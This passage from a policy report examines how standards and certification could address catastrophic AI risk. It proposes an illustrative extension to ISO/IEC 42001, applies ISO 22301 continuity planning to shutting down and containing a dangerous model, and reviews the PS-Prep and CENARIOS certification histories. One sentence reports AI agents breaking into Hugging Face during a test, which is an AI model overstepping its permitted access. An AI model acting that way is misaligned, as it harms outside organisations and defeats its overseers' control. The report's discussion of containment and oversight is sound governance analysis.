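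The evidence on uptake is thin and mostly concerns help for laboratories that have yet to adopt the standard. Chester and Marsico (2023), in *Piloting the ISO 35001:2019 Standard*, describe a joint project of the US Association of Public Health Laboratories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that began with two public health laboratories, one of them in New Hampshire. Laboratories can also apply to CDC for access to the text (*Access to ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organisations*, 2024). A pilot can show that a laboratory is able to put the standard into practice, but not that the standard prevents releases. If a serious release happened once in 500 laboratory-years, the expected number at two laboratories over three years would be about 0.01, so there would probably be none whether or not the laboratories were certified.

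ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) explains how to meet the existing requirements and adds no new ones. In its rationale, ISO called the guidance "seriously needed" because management systems based on risk assessment were relatively new to laboratories. The *ISO/TS 7446:2026 ISO 35001 Announcement* from ABSA International, a biosafety association whose members helped draft the guidance, mentions enhanced precautions for high-risk activities.

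A full revision of the standard will take longer. ISO published a short amendment on 1 February 2024, when it was adding the climate wording to other standards. It moved the standard to the revision stage on 28 November 2025, and the working group first met on 20 March 2026. ABSA International expects the new edition by November 2028, nine years after the first.

### An illustrative extension for catastrophic misuse

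The extension below is an illustration that no standards body has proposed. It adds seven requirements to ISO/IEC 42001, much as the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 added privacy requirements to ISO/IEC 27001. Because they would be requirements, a developer could not exclude them in its Statement of Applicability. Because of ISO's drafting rules, the extension would need a separate technical specification for its test methods and limits, and would require developers to use the current version of that specification.

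| Clause | Requirement | What an auditor would inspect | Does science support a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Assess biological, chemical and cyber attacks, theft of the weights, and any other route to mass casualties | A dated assessment of each scenario and the experts who contributed | For covering the list, yes; for a complete list, no |
| Threshold | Class a model as hazardous if it gives a novice a specified increase in success at a weapons-related task | The threshold, the date the developer adopted it and the studies behind its result | No |
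| Test evidence | Test a version that rarely refuses, with enough attempts to support every claim | The test plan, raw logs and a repeat of selected tests | For the number of attempts, yes; for realism, no |
| Security level | Protect the weights against a specified class of attacker | Access records and the report of a simulated attack by outsiders | For ordinary criminals, largely; for well-funded states, no |
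| Stopping rule | Withhold or withdraw a hazardous model unless its safeguards meet the specification | Release records and a withdrawal exercise | For the action, none needed; for the safeguards, no |
| Incident reporting | Report specified incidents and near misses to a public authority within 72 hours | The internal incident log beside the reports sent | None needed, because a deadline is a policy choice |
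| Auditor competence | Include an expert in AI evaluation and one in each hazard | Qualifications and a witnessed audit | Partly |

The list of scenarios would stop a developer from leaving out biology on the grounds that its objectives concern only accuracy and uptime. The list would go out of date, so the clause also requires developers to look for other routes to mass casualties. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards and recommends that a future standard make developers explain how they find new risks. It also recommends that developers define their baseline if they use marginal risk. An auditor would then notice if Birch changed its baseline from a search engine to a rival's model.

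The threshold is the hardest clause to write. Suppose 10% of novices using only a search engine can complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of a weapons process, and the specification counts a rise to 20% as hazardous. At the usual standards of evidence (5% significance and 80% power), a trial would need about 200 novices with the model and 200 without it. A trial with 20 in each group would usually miss the effect. Few developers will recruit 400 people for every model. Ziosi and colleagues recommend linking each threshold to severity and likelihood, but the data needed to do so are missing, and even a perfect trial would not supply them. An auditor could confirm that Birch had applied the specified figure, but not that the figure was right.

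Test evidence is easier to specify, because part of it is ordinary statistics. If Cedar claims that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1% of attempts, it needs 299 independent attempts with no successes to support the claim with 95% confidence. With one success, it needs 473. An auditor can do this calculation without knowing any virology, and would reject Cedar's 20 attempts as too few. But a real attacker's attempts are not independent. He learns from each refusal, tries for weeks and may share what works. No accepted method converts a developer's test results into an attacker's chance of success, so a specification could set the number of attempts, but its writers would have little basis for calling 1% safe.

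For security, the specification could describe classes of attacker, from an opportunistic thief to a state intelligence service. Companies already audit access controls and hire outsiders to attack their systems, so a pass mark for the less capable attackers is realistic. If a competent team spends a month trying to copy the model's weights and fails, an ordinary criminal would probably fail too. The same result is much weaker evidence that the controls would stop a state that can bribe an engineer or spend a year preparing.

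The stopping rule would fill the largest gap in ISO/IEC 42001 by preventing any manager at Birch from signing off a risk above the limit. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a developer decide in advance what actions an evaluation can lead to, including strengthening safeguards, stopping development and withholding release. The auditor could also choose a day and watch staff take a test deployment offline. For models that anyone can download, the decision to stop has to come before release, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Campos and colleagues recommend doing risk-management work even earlier, before the final training run, when plans are easier to change.

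Birch's case also shows where the extension would still depend on judgement. Its model is hazardous, and its safeguards stop 80% of attempts. Birch could release the model if the specification required 80%, but would have to withhold it if the specification required 95%. The stopping rule is clear in both cases, but the outcome depends on the required percentage, and no experiment has yet justified one.

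Incident reporting needs less science. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some frontier frameworks have channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating incidents, but it does not set this deadline or require developers to tell a public authority about near misses. The clause would have to cover incidents during the developer's own tests, such as those in 2026. A nonconformity would be an incident that the developer recorded in its internal log but did not report to the authority. Auditors would also have to avoid treating a long list of reports as a bad sign, or developers would stop reporting near misses.

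The clause on auditor competence would have to go in a separate document from the others because it binds the certification body. It would belong in a supplement to ISO/IEC 42006, just as the equivalent nuclear requirements are in ISO/TS 23406. Biosecurity specialists can show a degree and relevant work experience, but there is no established qualification for evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities. An accreditation body would have to rely on these evaluators' past work and on watching them perform an audit.

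### What standards bodies have proposed

Researchers have been asking for standards on catastrophic AI risk since before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, wrote recommendations to accompany NIST's AI risk framework, as a step towards such standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gave safety thresholds for frontier models as an example of what a group of like-minded governments could standardise. It rated one such group, the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy.

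The most direct project at a formal standards body is INCITS 594, an American effort to write a framework for the unique risks of frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS is a committee that ANSI accredits to write information-technology standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to join the project in June. The project was then at an early stage, and ANSI did not announce whether the framework would contain requirements or only guidance.

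The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, has considered two related projects, but neither extends ISO/IEC 42001 to catastrophic risk. In October 2024 it opened a ballot on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, which would contain no requirements. ISO justified the proposal by citing problems such as copyright infringement, attacks through prompts and unclear responsibilities among the companies involved. Singapore proposed a testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, when SC 42 met there in April 2026 (InDiplomacy, 2026). It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, the aim is to make results reproducible and comparable. Common test methods would help with the test-evidence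 clause, but they would not set a pass mark.

The European work mostly concerns other systems. The European Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC for standards on the AI Act's high-risk provisions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. For developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* points to a voluntary code of practice instead. Drafting of the standards fell behind schedule, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted one of the resulting documents, a quality-management standard, in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*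 (2026).

Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has the most detailed published plan for auditing catastrophic AI risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes an addition to its AI Controls Matrix, a set of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The timetable runs as follows:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Write controls, a catalogue of high-risk scenarios and evidence requirements |
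| October to December 2026 | Develop tests, for example of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) |
| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries and a report on the state of controls |

Like the illustrative extension, the plan includes both required evidence, such as runtime logs, and tests of whether a kill switch works under pressure. It also includes assessor training, which nuclear certification suggests is essential. However, the control families named so far are autonomy limits, tool governance and containment, so the annex seems to be more about losing control of AI systems than about a novice with a pathogen. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), reporting on the launch, found no specific control text. Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic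 Risk Annex* names the funder Coefficient Giving as founding benefactor and gives a target completion date of December 2027.

The annex could eventually connect to ISO certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes an existing designation that builds on ISO/IEC 42001, and the annex belongs to the same programme. Because the Alliance is not bound by ISO's drafting rules, it could put a management duty and a numerical limit in one document. But the Alliance would have to earn the recognition that governments give an ISO standard.

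### Would an extension fix immature methods in place?

An extension could combine the specific duties in developers' frameworks with the routine upkeep that standards require. Ziosi and colleagues see promise in this, partly because frameworks often don't explain why a threshold was chosen or how a test result translates into a level of risk. An extension would also be harder to change than a developer's own framework. Anthropic's board could replace the company's commitment to pause, but it could not rewrite a standard that other companies and auditors had agreed on.

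Carnegie Endowment (2024), however, argues that precise standards are harder to write for a technology as new and complex as AI than for established sectors. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that the right tests for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are hard to specify in advance because a general-purpose model's capabilities are hard to predict. The Forum represents frontier developers, who have an interest in keeping their freedom, but its argument is a good one. A bad test would do more harm in a standard than in one company's framework, because it would mislead everyone who relies on the certificate. It would also give developers a reason to prepare their models for that test and spend less on better tests.

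The time it takes to develop a standard makes the problem worse. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, so a project started in June 2026 on the longest schedule would finish in June 2029. ISO has faster routes, such as adopting an outside organisation's existing specification, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to write rules that suit them. Their interviewees thought large technology companies already had great influence on the committees, although some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

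Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should handle well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster institutions. Their case study was fairness in language models, and the conclusion does not automatically apply to catastrophic risk, because people disagree about what fairness is but almost everybody agrees that a mass-casualty attack is a harm. People still disagree about how much risk of an attack to accept in return for a useful model, however, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide that either.

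The objection is much stronger against pass marks than against most other clauses. A requirement to assess biological misuse, keep raw test logs, rehearse a withdrawal or report an incident within 72 hours will remain valid when someone invents a better evaluation. Ziosi worked on both papers, and their positions are compatible if the standard contains these duties, which change more slowly, and a separate specification contains the numbers. One model for such cooperation is NIST's "zero drafts", which gather public comments before a proposal goes to a standards body. AI safety institutes also have staff who develop evaluations.

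Who writes the specification would then matter more than the standard itself. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum has publicly supported INCITS 594, and the Forum has the technical knowledge to write thresholds and update them every few months. But if the Forum wrote them, developers would again be choosing their own limits, though jointly. A public institute would be more independent, but it would need access to the models and would have to keep the thresholds up to date.

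## What can business-continuity certification show about preparedness?

Preparedness is an organisation's readiness to prevent, withstand and respond to a harmful event. ISO 22301, the standard for business-continuity management, covers only part of this: keeping the organisation's own products and services available. The current edition, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2019), defines business continuity as the capability to keep delivering them "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity during a disruption". The standard already requires organisations to rehearse for emergencies, so an AI extension that required developers to rehearse withdrawing a model could borrow from it.

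The 2019 edition added no requirements to the original 2012 edition, but it moved almost everything specific to continuity into clause 8. A third edition is at the committee stage, and the comment period on ISO's draft closed on 10 May 2026.

### From impact analysis to exercise

Clause 8 begins with a business impact analysis, in which the organisation works out how the harm from losing each activity grows over time. The harm becomes unacceptable at what BSI (2024) calls the maximum acceptable outage. The organisation also decides the minimum level of service it must maintain and sets a recovery time objective, its target time for getting an activity running again. It then assesses what could cause a disruption, chooses solutions such as a spare data centre, writes plans for using them and rehearses those plans.

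Suppose a developer sells a model that hospitals use to write up consultations. Hospitals can cope without it for four hours before they start cancelling appointments, so the developer sets four hours as the maximum acceptable outage. Its recovery plan takes three hours. In March, the developer holds an exercise on a weekday afternoon, with the recovery team already in the room.

| Step | Plan (minutes) | March exercise (minutes) | A bad Sunday night (minutes) |
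|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure and decide to act | 20 | Not tested | 20 |
| Reach the team | 40 | Not tested | 120 |
| Restore the service from backup | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Check it and reopen | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 130 | 270 |

An auditor who reads the exercise report closely will see that the exercise skipped the first two steps, so the comfortable-looking recovery time of 2 hours 10 minutes understates how long an outage would last. If the developer needs two hours to reach its team on a Sunday night, the outage will last four and a half hours. The auditor can ask for call-out records and whether anyone has changed the plan now that restoring the backup has taken 100 minutes instead of 90.

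An auditor can cite several requirements on exercises. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 22301:2019 8.5*, a commercial paraphrase, exercises must follow planned scenarios with clear aims, take place at planned intervals and after significant changes, and lead to formal reports. The organisation must then act on the results. A slow response in an exercise is not in itself a nonconformity, because finding faults is part of an exercise's purpose. The auditor would record a nonconformity if last year's report had found that nobody could reach the team at night and the developer had done nothing about it.

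A single passed exercise, like a small sample of records with no errors, is weak evidence that a plan is reliable. A plan that fails one time in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten yearly exercises in a row. An exercise that an organisation designs for itself is also an easier test than a real emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

The developer chose the four-hour limit, just as it chooses its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO presents its business-continuity standard as a way to assess an organisation's ability to meet "its own business continuity needs and obligations". A developer that chose two days could therefore pass with a much slower plan, unless a law or contract required a faster recovery. However, an outage is far easier to measure than the yearly chance of an attack, and an auditor can check whether the developer meets its limit by timing the recovery.

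The developer also chooses the scope. The *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), by the certification body ISOQAR, explains that an organisation may include only one product in one country and may state how large an incident its system will address. Everything the product depends on then falls within the scope, even if the scope statement doesn't mention it. A scope limited to the hospital service would include its data centre, backups and support staff, but probably not a research model that no customer uses.

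### When the safe response is to shut down

Suppose the developer's safety team learns that the hospital model is giving users working instructions for a biological weapon. The service is running normally, so the continuity plan has nothing to recover. The safest response is to switch the model off within minutes and keep it off until someone has fixed the problem, which could take weeks. That would exceed the developer's own four-hour limit.

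A good continuity plan could undo the shutdown of a dangerous model. Software that detects the outage and restarts the service in a second data centre would bring the model back online, as would restoring it from a backup. Staff who have practised restoring the service quickly for years may also mistake the shutdown for a fault.

The impact analysis similarly covers the harm from stopping an activity, including harm to patients whose appointments the hospitals cancel, but not the harm from letting it continue. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI could have met every availability target for its own products while another company suffered the damage.

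ISO 22301 does not forbid a safety shutdown, and its defenders can cite some support for one. ISO lists protecting life, property and the environment among the benefits of a continuity system. ISOQAR advises that an organisation may owe a duty of care to many outsiders, and should identify requirements they have implied but not stated. An auditor could reasonably ask how the developer's continuity plan handles a shutdown ordered for safety. But if the developer had no answer, the auditor would probably struggle to find a requirement that the developer had breached.

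The developer can reduce the conflict by keeping an older, less capable model ready. While the dangerous model was off, hospitals would get a poorer service that still met the agreed minimum. A shutdown would also be less costly, so managers would have less reason to delay it.

Continuity methods fit better if the developer applies them to its safeguards as well as its product. Birch, the hypothetical developer that released a hazardous model, expected 0.2 deaths a year with its safeguards and one without them. If the safeguards were down for 10% of the year, expected deaths would rise to 0.28 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or higher if attackers waited for the outages. Birch could set a ten-minute limit for monitoring outages and stop the model whenever an outage lasted longer.

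Much of the rest of ISO 22301 can be adapted to containing a model:

| Part of the system | In a continuity plan | In a containment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | How long the service may be down | How long a dangerous model may stay online |
| Command roles | Who declares an emergency and starts the recovery | Who may shut the model down at any hour, and who must approve a restart |
| Communication | Contacts and spare channels for customers and suppliers | The same, plus public authorities and likely victims |
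| Dependencies | Everything needed to run the service | Every place where a copy of the model is running |
| Exercises | A timed recovery | A timed shutdown of every copy, with automatic restarts disabled |

Command roles and communication need the least change for AI incidents. ISOQAR advises making one member of top management accountable for the system, naming spokespersons in advance, and deciding the point at which the organisation must speak out. A developer that had settled these points would lose less time when an incident began outside working hours. It would still have to work out how to warn outsiders, because it has contact details for its customers but may not know who the victims of an attack will be.

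### The rise and fade of PS-Prep

The United States once tried to use certificates of this kind to prepare businesses across the country for disasters. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the private sector remained largely unprepared, and recommended that the Department of Homeland Security promote a preparedness standard. *Voluntary Private Sector Accreditation and Certification Preparedness Program* (2008), a notice from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, records that the Commission also believed conformity should define the standard of care a company legally owes, and that insurers and credit-rating services should look closely at conformity.

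Congress ordered a certification programme in August 2007, and DHS named it PS-Prep. The statute, *Voluntary private sector preparedness accreditation and certification program* in the U.S. Code, made certification voluntary and included none of the Commission's legal or financial incentives. It required certifiers to carry liability insurance. To keep them independent, it also barred them from having a stake in the firms they certified or in any organisation that sold preparedness advice.

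The statute gave DHS 210 days, until 29 February 2008, to appoint an organisation to run accreditation. FEMA, which led the programme, signed a contract with ANAB, the US accreditation body, on 12 June, about three and a half months late. It then consulted widely on which standards to adopt, because it did not want to impose a single federal standard. ANSI's *DHS Adopts Standards for Private Sector Emergency Preparedness Program* (2010) reports that DHS announced its choice of three on 15 June 2010:

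| Standard | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS SPC.1-2009 | ASIS International | Organisational resilience, including security and continuity |
| NFPA 1600 | National Fire Protection Association | Disaster and emergency management, and business continuity |
| BS 25999 | British Standards Institution | Business continuity |

That year, BP's apparent lack of preparedness for disaster prompted the chairmen of two congressional committees to press DHS and FEMA to move faster, according to the trade publication Domestic Preparedness. ANAB issued its guidance for certifiers in September 2010. In March 2012, more than four and a half years after the law passed, AT&T became the first certified company, as reported in Government Technology's *AT&T Becomes First Company to Receive DHS Disaster Certification*.

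In May 2014 the programme replaced outdated standards, according to FEMA's *About PS-Prep*. ISO 22301 replaced BS 25999, and AT&T renewed its certification under the new standard. FEMA last updated that page in November 2016.

PS-Prep seems to have faded without formally ending. The statute was still in the US Code in June 2025. FEMA's *Emergency Management Programs and Standards*, a training page still online in 2024, describes the programme as "primarily serving as a resource" for private and non-profit organisations. In August 2026, ANAB's *PS-Prep* page still described accreditation for certifiers but listed the 2013 edition of NFPA 1600, although FEMA had already switched to the 2016 edition.

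No reliable count of certified firms has been found. Congress told DHS to publish a list, but only of firms that consented, so even a complete official list could have understated the total. FEMA's *Partner Resources* directs readers to a list of certifiers, not of certified firms. The best clue is AT&T's claim in *Disaster Ready*, written in or after 2016, to be the first private-sector company and the "only communications company" certified to ISO 22301 under PS-Prep. This suggests that few firms had followed, though some in other industries may have.

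### Why few firms seem to have applied

Delay and lack of money hurt the programme early on. In *PS-Prep Gives Us a Winner More Than Four Years Later*, an opinion piece for Defense Media Network, the former DHS official Richard Cooper blames Congress for never funding the programme, and DHS for turf battles and weak leadership. Marcus Pollock, who had worked on PS-Prep, replied that the programme did have turf battles and little money, but that public consultation was worth the time it took. Both are insiders with reputations at stake, but they agree on the main facts.

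Neither problem explains the years after 2012, when any firm could apply. FEMA also had some money for promotion. It published the *Business Protection Toolkit* (2012), which advised small firms, corporations and non-profit organisations, and hired the communications firm IGS to attract early adopters.

Low awareness probably played a part. Domestic Preparedness' *PS-Prep Is It Relevant?* reports a September 2010 survey of the publication's readers and advisers. Most of the readers who responded knew less about the programme than they wanted to. Very few readers responded, and DHS had adopted the standards only three months earlier, so the survey is weak evidence of awareness in later years. But the respondents worked in preparedness, and ordinary business owners presumably knew even less.

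Cost is a plausible explanation for small firms. Congress required separate certification methods for them, and FEMA considered letting them declare their own conformity or rely on a statement from a customer. Cost is a much weaker explanation for large companies. AT&T had invested more than $600 million in network disaster recovery since 1991, and an audit would have added little to that spending.

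The American Red Cross's Ready Rating programme, which gave organisations a tool for scoring their own preparedness and tracking their progress, offers a rough comparison with PS-Prep. Cooper writes that Ready Rating attracted hundreds of organisations while PS-Prep had one. Some commenters had asked FEMA for graded results, but PS-Prep certificates were pass or fail, at least at first, so a firm that met most of the requirements got no credit for doing so. The comparison suggests that firms will take part if a scheme is easy and rewards partial progress, but, as Cooper more or less concedes, scoring yourself is a far smaller commitment than an external audit.

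The lack of a clear benefit is the best explanation for why large firms did not apply. Domestic Preparedness reported that private-sector participants at a November 2010 briefing asked why they should give PS-Prep priority over the resilience plans they already had. Pollock likewise wrote that officials had little influence to help them make the business case. FEMA had suggested that the standards and the certifiers' services might qualify for liability protection under a law on anti-terrorism technology, depending on the facts of each case. It also hoped that companies would consult the public list instead of auditing their own suppliers. That could have given suppliers a commercial reason to apply, much as reactor operators give makers of nuclear parts a reason to seek ISO 19443, but there is little sign that it happened. Nobody appears to have surveyed the firms that did not apply, so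 the evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect.

Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are few and know about certification, and several already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates because customers ask for them. But a customer who wants a service to keep running has no particular reason to ask for proof that the developer can shut it down. The people who would benefit most from such proof are potential victims, who buy nothing from the developer and so have no bargaining power. A voluntary certificate for containment would therefore have a weaker commercial case than PS-Prep had, unless insurers or the AI audit laws of 2025 and 2026 put pressure on developers to obtain one.

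### Did it improve preparedness?

PS-Prep may have improved preparedness even though it attracted few firms. FEMA offered businesses three routes: following good practice, preparing to a standard without an audit, or obtaining a certificate. A manufacturer that read the guidance and moved its backups out of a flood zone without seeking a certificate would be better prepared but wouldn't appear in any count of certificates. Firms could also hold an ISO 22301 certificate without taking part in the US programme. FEMA's 2016 case studies included British certificate holders such as Vodafone UK, perhaps because it had few American examples.

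AT&T's certificate is weak evidence of improvement for the opposite reason. The company had built its business-continuity programme in 2005, before PS-Prep existed, and says it has maintained disaster plans for more than a century. By the time it described its recertification, it had sent recovery equipment to disaster areas more than 70 times and was holding several rehearsals a year. An auditor could confirm a great deal about AT&T's preparedness, but most of it was in place before certification. AT&T says the yearly external audit "constantly holds us to a higher standard". That may be true, but the company does not name a fault that an auditor found or a recovery that became faster as a result.

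A fair test would compare how quickly certified and uncertified firms restored service after the same storm, and how quickly both groups had done so before the first group was certified. Only one certified firm is known, and even with a handful, chance differences between storms and networks would hide any effect. Congress required DHS to review the programme's effectiveness every year. Those reviews might have produced better evidence, but FEMA's history of PS-Prep mentions no results from them.

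## What happened when nanotechnology and pandemic precautions were certified?

Firms that joined PS-Prep were preparing for storms, fires and power cuts, which engineers understand fairly well. Nanotechnology firms in 2007 and building managers in 2020 sought certificates for hazards that scientists were still investigating. Auditors of AI developers face a similar problem, because knowledge about the models and their safeguards is also changing.

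### A certificate for an unsettled hazard

Nanomaterials are particles or fibres that typically measure less than 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. A familiar substance can behave differently at that size, which makes it useful in paint or sunscreen but also means safety data on larger particles may not apply.

In February 2007 the Innovation Society, a Swiss consultancy, and TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, announced CENARIOS (Certifiable Nanospecific Risk Management and Monitoring System). According to Semiconductor Digest's *Innovation Society and TÜV SÜD develop "world's first" certifiable nanosafety label* (2007), the certificate would show that risk-management processes met a "state-of-the-art" standard and would build confidence among customers, authorities, investors, insurers and the public.

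In July 2007 two Swiss federal offices reported that too little was known about the sources, toxicity and environmental behaviour of synthetic nanoparticles to assess their risks conclusively. Standard measurement methods were also mostly missing. *Regulation of Nanotechnology in Consumer Products* (Meili, Lemke and Widmer, 2007), the conference report that presents CENARIOS, summarises these findings. TÜV SÜD awarded the first certificate two months after the Swiss report.

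The certificate applied to the firm's system for managing risks to workers, consumers and the environment. It could not mean that a product was safe, and its developers did not claim that it did. The fullest description is a chapter in Murphy, McAlea and Mullins (2016), *Managing Risk in Nanotechnology*, two of whose authors worked for the Innovation Society. The certification standard had five parts, covering general requirements, staff, organisation, risk assessment and monitoring, and the treatment and communication of risk.

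The part on risk assessment was the most specific to nanotechnology. A firm had to keep a database of current research and judge whether each finding applied to humans, agreed with other findings, and came from a reliable source. The firm then placed each risk on a grid with six classes of probability and six of consequence. This semi-quantitative method ranks risks in classes because there are too few data to calculate them. If the information was inadequate even for that, the firm might have to run further tests.

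The results went into risk assessment sheets, which recorded what was known about a product's possible hazards over its life cycle. Nanowerk's *Communication tools for nanomaterial products along the value chain* (2010) explains that firms could use the sheets to prepare safety data sheets for customers and to meet documentation duties under REACH, the EU's chemicals law. A paint maker could then learn about a hazard its particle supplier had found. Firms also had to plan how they would communicate before, during and after a crisis.

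To keep all this current, a firm monitored toxicology research and changes in regulation, public opinion and legal liability. Many studies of nanoparticle toxicity were badly designed and drew wrong conclusions, according to the chapter in Murphy and colleagues, so somebody competent had to decide which ones to believe.

An auditor could check whether a certified firm had considered new evidence about carbon nanotubes, but not whether it had chosen the right consequence class for them. In 2008 researchers reported that nanotubes placed in the abdominal cavity of mice had effects like those of asbestos. A certified firm that handled nanotubes should have recorded the study, noted that the subjects were mice and that workers are exposed in other ways, and reconsidered the nanotubes' consequence class. If the study was still missing from the database at the next yearly audit, the auditor would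 have had good grounds to record a nonconformity. But if one firm had moved nanotubes up two classes and another had left them where they were, both could have kept their certificates by recording their reasons, like Alder and Birch with their different risk criteria.

Reviewers disagreed about how well the scheme dealt with uncertainty. Subramanian, Semenzin and colleagues compared five nanotechnology frameworks on seven criteria in *Sustainable nanotechnology decision support system*. They credited all five with adapting to new information, but did not credit CENARIOS with considering uncertainty or including stakeholders. The chapter in Murphy and colleagues, which shares several authors with that comparison, presents the semi-quantitative method as explicitly taking uncertainty into account. Both views are defensible, because ranking risks in classes is a sensible response to poor data,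 but the resulting grid doesn't show how much evidence the firm had for placing a risk in the middle.

### How Bühler PARTEC used it

Bühler PARTEC, the first company to be certified, was a unit of about 30 employees within the Swiss engineering group Bühler. It made liquids containing suspended nanoparticles for products such as lacquers, cosmetics and dental materials. Semiconductor Digest's *Bühler Partec's nano risk management system certified* (2007) reports that the company introduced the system because no uniform laws governed nanoparticles, and that it assessed the risks of each product it processed.

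In *Näf guides first nanotech risk management certification*, Hans Näf, who chaired PARTEC's supervisory board, described to McIntyre the work involved. The full documentation was 230 pages long, so the company wrote a shorter version for staff and put it on the intranet. When PARTEC wanted to develop a new product, it had to inform its monitors at TÜV SÜD and the Innovation Society. It hired nobody for the system, and the unit's manager also served as risk manager.

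Setting up the system cost $100,000, including internal costs, and Näf expected continuing certification to cost about $30,000 a year. That is roughly $3,300 per employee at the start and $1,000 per employee a year afterwards. A group with 6,600 employees could easily afford this, but it would have been a serious expense for an independent firm of PARTEC's size.

The unit's manager later said that he "rests much more easily" with the system in place, according to Nanowerk's *CENARIOS on track to become global nanotechnology safety standard* (2008), an article the Innovation Society supplied. Näf said that monitoring helped PARTEC avoid taking product development in a bad direction. Neither man named a product that PARTEC had changed or dropped, or an exposure it had reduced, so the published evidence of benefit consists of satisfied managers' opinions.

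The certifier's independence was also weaker than it would be under ISO/IEC 17021-1. One TÜV SÜD department helped build PARTEC's system, and another certified it. Näf stressed that the two were completely separate, but an accredited certifier would probably still struggle to defend the arrangement, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers from consultancy. The Innovation Society helped write the scheme's standard, helped PARTEC apply it and promoted the scheme at its own conferences.

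Outsiders also had little information at first about what certification required, because TÜV SÜD did not publish the standard until September 2008, a year after PARTEC was certified. Auditors usually spent two or three days on site. They could not verify every requirement in that time, so they used questionnaires on the main ones. But firms had to be recertified every year, rather than every three years as with ISO certificates.

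### One known certificate

PARTEC appears to have been the only company ever certified. In December 2010, the Institute of Technology Assessment (2010) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences reported that only one company had begun the process. The scheme's developers later produced an online questionnaire that drew on the records of "a previous certification", in the singular. Neither source is a complete register, so other companies may have been certified later.

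Other voluntary schemes for nanotechnology also attracted few participants, as the Austrian institute's survey shows:

| Scheme | What it offered | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| UK Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Reporting data on nanomaterials to government | 12 complete responses in two years, and one more after a telephone campaign |
| US Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program | Reporting data on nanomaterials to government | 29 companies by the end of 2008 |
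| Hohenstein Quality Label | A label for textiles that use nanotechnology | Four products in over five years |
| Nano Inside | A quality seal for products | One product in almost three years |
| CENARIOS | A certified risk-management system | One company |

The British scheme asked firms for sensitive data without making clear who would see it, and collecting the data cost small firms a lot. CENARIOS avoided the first problem by keeping each firm's data private, but the Austrian institute called the process complicated and tedious and compared the effort involved to ISO 9000 certification.

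Participants at the developers' 2007 conference had predicted another obstacle, that large firms in heavily regulated industries such as pharmaceuticals were unlikely to adopt CENARIOS because they usually had risk-management systems already. Participants thought the monitoring could still be useful to these firms, but of the five imaginary companies they discussed, they thought CENARIOS would suit a packaging manufacturer best. The remaining potential customers were mainly smaller firms, for which the cost mattered most.

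Switzerland's six largest retailers did adopt a code asking suppliers to show that they managed nanotechnology risks. But suppliers could apparently do so without a CENARIOS certificate, so the retailers created less demand for it than reactor operators create for ISO 19443 certification.

Like PS-Prep, CENARIOS faded without a clear end. By 2016 it had become part of a decision tool funded by the European Union, as a free questionnaire with 31 statements that a firm could confirm or deny. A firm that answered "no" received advice on how to improve, but even a perfect score did not earn a certificate. RIVM (2017), the Dutch public health institute, still listed CENARIOS as a tool, and a later review, *Risk Governance of Nanomaterials*, describes the web version. At least one other company, the reinsurer Gen Re, adopted a similar monitoring approach in 2014 to follow nanotechnology risks in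 its own business.

Later firms and institutions therefore used the scheme's method more than its certificate. Similarly, the European standards body CEN (2016) published a technical specification on nanotechnology activities that is expressly not intended for certification.

### Pandemic precautions

During COVID-19, far more organisations faced the same problem, and it arose much faster. In spring 2020, hotels, offices and airports wanted to reassure visitors, and many people believed contaminated surfaces were an important route of infection.

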